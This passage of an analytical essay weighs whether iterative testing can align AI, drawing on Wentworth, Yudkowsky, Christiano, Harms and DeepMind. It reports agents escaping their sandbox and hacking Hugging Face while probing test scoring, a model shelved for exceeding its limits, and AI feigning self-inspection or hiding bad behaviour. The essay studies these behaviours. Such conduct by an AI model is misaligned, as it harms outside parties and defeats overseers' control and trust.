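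Developers can limit the damage by keeping some tests out of training, as Anthropic did in its August experiment. They can also estimate how many flaws they are missing by having two teams search the same model separately. Say one team finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so if the searches are independent, it probably found about half of all flaws. That suggests a total of 30, of which the teams together have found 25. The true total is higher if both teams tend to overlook the same flaws, which seems likely when the model was trained on human judgements.

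### Unasked questions and unmeasurable goals

Some failures stay hidden because nobody thinks to look for them. Wentworth imagines asking a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that anyone could build in a garage. The design works, and he publishes it. He never asks whether someone could easily turn the generator into a bomb, though the model would have told him that they could if he had asked. More tests of how well the generator produces power would not have revealed the danger.

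An AI could suggest questions, but people would still have to judge its answers. In another of Wentworth's examples, a medieval lord faces an enemy who knows how to make gunpowder. The process involves dung, coal and brimstone, and looks no more threatening to the lord than a shaman's ceremony. If one AI warns him that the powder will explode and another claims that the ceremony lets the enemy see from afar, he doesn't know enough to tell which is right. He could try making the powder himself, but he would be mixing explosives on the instructions of an AI he has no reason to trust. Choosing a human expert to consult is similarly difficult, since people who know little about a subject are bad at recognising who is good at it.

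Most current safety benchmarks test for risks that people have already thought of. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test for known types of risk with predetermined triggers. Another 33 look for new forms of a risk that people already expect, and only two look for risks that nobody had anticipated. One improvement the review gives as an example is having language models write large numbers of new tests, which has already revealed unexpected behaviour.

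In other cases people know what they want but can't measure it. Wentworth quotes Paul Christiano's example of a voter named Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different arguments and see which ones work. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants can't use trial and error in the same way, because convincing Bob is not a sign of success. Christiano still thinks data is useful for such goals, but only to people who understand what they are doing well enough to interpret it. Wentworth considers this the most fundamental of the problems he describes, because working out what people want from AI is a central part of alignment.

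### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument would apply even if people knew what they wanted and measured it well. In a list of reasons to expect disaster, which MIRI published in 2022, he argues that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", when an AI first becomes capable enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. Developers can correct earlier mistakes, but nobody would be left to correct a mistake on that try. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, makes the same contrast in an interview with 80,000 Hours, noting that when an experimental aeroplane crashes, its designers can change the design.

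Yudkowsky thinks people could solve alignment if they had 100 years and unlimited retries. He worries that simple, reliable solutions often take a long time to find. Most neural networks, for example, used a component called the sigmoid for decades before researchers validated and popularised the ReLU, a simpler alternative. He expects the first dangerous AI to rely on alignment methods that, like the sigmoid, researchers would replace with simpler, more reliable ones if they had more time.

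Christiano replied that Yudkowsky often conflates the claim that alignment has to succeed the first time it really matters with the claim that people can't learn much about it from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano accepts the first claim but rejects the second, because researchers can already study toy versions of alignment failures and try to meet standards of interpretability that no current method satisfies. He thinks the lack of a second chance makes the problem much harder for institutions than for scientists. In most fields, companies have to fix a product that doesn't work. With AI, a company could ignore unsolved problems until it was too late.

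He also doubts that there will be one decisive try. If a series of increasingly capable systems each pose some danger, people could learn from one before they build the next. But imperfect methods would then have to work repeatedly. A method with a 95% chance of working on each of ten dangerous systems would have about a 60% chance of working on all ten if the failures were independent.

### Whether to focus on futures where iteration fails

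Wentworth concludes that researchers should concentrate on futures where feedback loops fail in these ways. If developers can align AI by trying designs, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, they will probably do so, and humanity will probably survive. The futures in which AI kills everyone are therefore mostly ones where that process fails, so those are where extra research can most reduce the risk of extinction.

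Ren and colleagues distrust abstract arguments about alignment, but they use much the same reasoning when they advise leaving alone the problems that larger models will fix. In both cases, the value of research depends on what would happen without it.

Critics object that iteration can work to varying degrees, since feedback can be more or less prompt and accurate. They argue that in some futures companies' ordinary efforts might fall just short of what is needed, and that a little more work on iterative methods would be most valuable in those cases. Wentworth replied that such borderline futures are too rare to matter, because it would take an odd coincidence for all of the industry's engineering to fail and for one more line of research on RLHF to make the difference.

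Another objection is that researchers should consider how much progress they can make, as well as how much progress a given future would require. Most technical fields advance through iteration, so research that can't rely on iteration may achieve very little.

A simple calculation can combine the two objections. Suppose a project on iterative methods would raise the chance of survival by 10 percentage points in borderline futures, and another project would raise it by 1 point in futures where iteration fails completely. Neither would have any effect elsewhere.

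| Chance of a borderline future | Chance that iteration fails completely | Gain from iterative project | Gain from other project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 6% | 60% | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |
| 20% | 45% | 2 points | 0.45 points |

The iterative project is better whenever borderline futures are more than a tenth as likely as those in which iteration fails. If the other project would raise the chance of survival by only 0.1 points, the threshold falls to a hundredth. So even if Wentworth is right that borderline futures are rare, he could be wrong about what to work on. MIRI's record is some evidence that progress without experiments is slow, though it comes from a small number of people.

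His argument also assumes that somebody will do the ordinary engineering. One more researcher who follows his advice can reasonably rely on companies to do that work, but if most safety researchers followed it, some futures that now look easy might become borderline.

The most useful reply may be that researchers can sometimes turn a problem that resists iteration into one that allows it. ARC's exchanges between a builder and a breaker did this, and so do model organisms. Waiting for a problem to appear in a commercial product might therefore fail even if iterating on a deliberately built example would succeed. Wentworth agrees that making hidden problems visible enough to work on is one of the main ways forward, and values interpretability for this reason. The remaining dispute is whether a method that works on an artificial example will also work on the real problem.

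### Harms on careful iteration

Harms accepts that Wentworth's problems are serious but doubts that they make failure certain. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), he considers whether people could start with a roughly corrigible AI and improve it step by step. A corrigible AI helps people correct it or shut it down. Harms assumes very favourable conditions, in which the AI is about as capable as a thousand fast, brilliant people, reasons in readable text, and is overseen by a wise and careful person. Specialists also examine its internal activity and set traps to see whether it misbehaves when it thinks nobody is watching. He still thinks trying this with superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail.

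His hope rests largely on the goal of corrigibility. A corrigible AI would report its own flaws, so even an imperfectly corrigible one might help people find what they had missed. A critic replied that training can only reward an AI for appearing to search its own mind for problems. Pretending may be easier than searching, and people would find it hard to tell the difference.

Harms compares this to teaching algebra. A student who gives the right answers might be cheating or watching the teacher's face, but the teacher can set harder questions, leave the room or ask for an essay. Each test the student passes should make the teacher more confident. In Harms's dialogue, a sceptic objects that tests of ability don't reveal motives. Harms answers that behaviour can reveal something about motives, as when beavers build dams over loudspeakers that play the sound of running water, but beavers don't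 know that anyone is studying them.

As with a proxy task, one pass is weak evidence of understanding if a cheat would probably pass too, though repeated passes can provide stronger evidence. Suppose the teacher starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the student understands algebra, and that a student who does will pass each test 95% of the time. If a cheat passes each test 80% of the time, and the results are independent, ten passes in a row raise the probability that the student understands algebra to about 85%. If a cheat also passes 95% of the time, the probability stays at 50% however many tests the student passes. Harms's critic thinks testing AI is usually worse than this, because people misunderstand how their observations relate to what they care about, and may even update in the wrong direction.

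Harms offers a rough estimate of the chance of success. He gives a sudden jump in capability a 25% chance of causing disaster, deception 50%, and confusion about the goal 70%. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the three dangers are independent. The chance of success could be as high as 30% if they tended to occur together, or close to zero if they mostly occurred in different futures. Harms presents the estimate as thinking out loud and wonders whether he has left out other dangers. Two more with a 50% chance each would reduce 11% to about 3%.

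### If progress comes in jumps

Researchers can learn about later systems from earlier ones only if the two are reasonably similar. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities won't jump far ahead when inputs such as computing power and research effort increase gradually. If this holds, the company can test its approach and correct mistaken assumptions as capabilities grow. If AI went in one step from chatbots to systems that could replace all human work, the company thinks it would very probably have failed to foresee some major problem.

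Suppose a failure first appears in a harmless form at one level of capability and becomes catastrophic at a higher level. Developers get a warning only if they test a system between the two levels. If the levels are *g* apart and each tested system is *s* ahead of the last, at least one system will fall in the gap when *s* is no larger than *g*. When *s* is larger, and the gap is equally likely to fall anywhere, the chance of a warning is *g*/*s*. If *s* is four times *g*, developers will get no warning of three out of four such failures, on average.

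Smooth progress isn't enough if developers take large steps. They could do so by training a much bigger model without testing any intermediate ones, or through a sudden improvement in training methods. A small *s* also doesn't help if *g* is zero, as it might be for an AI that behaves well until it is capable enough to succeed at something worse. A model organism could provide some warning of that failure, but only if it resembled the real case.

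DeepMind's assumption also doesn't limit how fast progress can be in calendar time. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, capability could still rise smoothly with inputs but pass through the whole gap in a week. Developers might see the warning but have no time to understand it. If the assumption is false, finding and fixing problems as they appear becomes much less reliable, and work that doesn't depend on seeing a failure first, such as theory or limits on how far a single training run can go, becomes more valuable.

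### Warnings in 2026

By early 2026, some researchers had become much more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job in December because he thought current strategies would be enough to keep AI under human control. In January, David Dalrymple, a programme director at ARIA, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no more progress.

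In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, studied the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

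Earlier tests had given some warning. As a precaution, OpenAI had treated a model as highly capable at hacking since February, according to its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*. Anthropic's April experiment had shown that agents would attack a scoring system in ways its designers had not foreseen. But that experiment involved nine agents, and neither result showed that hundreds might cooperate to reach an outside company. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* covers 40 agent benchmarks, 34 of which run in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from real systems. Such tests can show what agents do inside the sandbox, but people who rely on them usually assume that the sandbox is secure.

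Someone who trusts iteration can point out that the attack was not catastrophic and that investigators learned a lot from it, as Christiano expects people to do from early failures. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view can reply that the test itself caused the harm, which is what Carlsmith feared might happen with an AI that is good at hacking. The feedback was also slow. The attack ended on 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, but OpenAI didn't conclude that its agents were probably responsible until the 20th, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Although a week is a short delay in most research, it could be a long one with a more capable system.

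In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to make public in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). This feedback identified a serious problem before the public could use the model, and OpenAI acted on it even though doing so set back its own plans. But we can't tell from this success how many other problems the tests missed.

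What OpenAI does next will affect how much anyone can learn from those tests. If it finds and fixes the reason the model exceeded its limits, the failure will have been ordinary, useful feedback. If it trains the model until the same tests no longer detect the behaviour, Wentworth's warning will apply, and passing the tests will be much weaker evidence that the model is safe than failing them was that it was dangerous.
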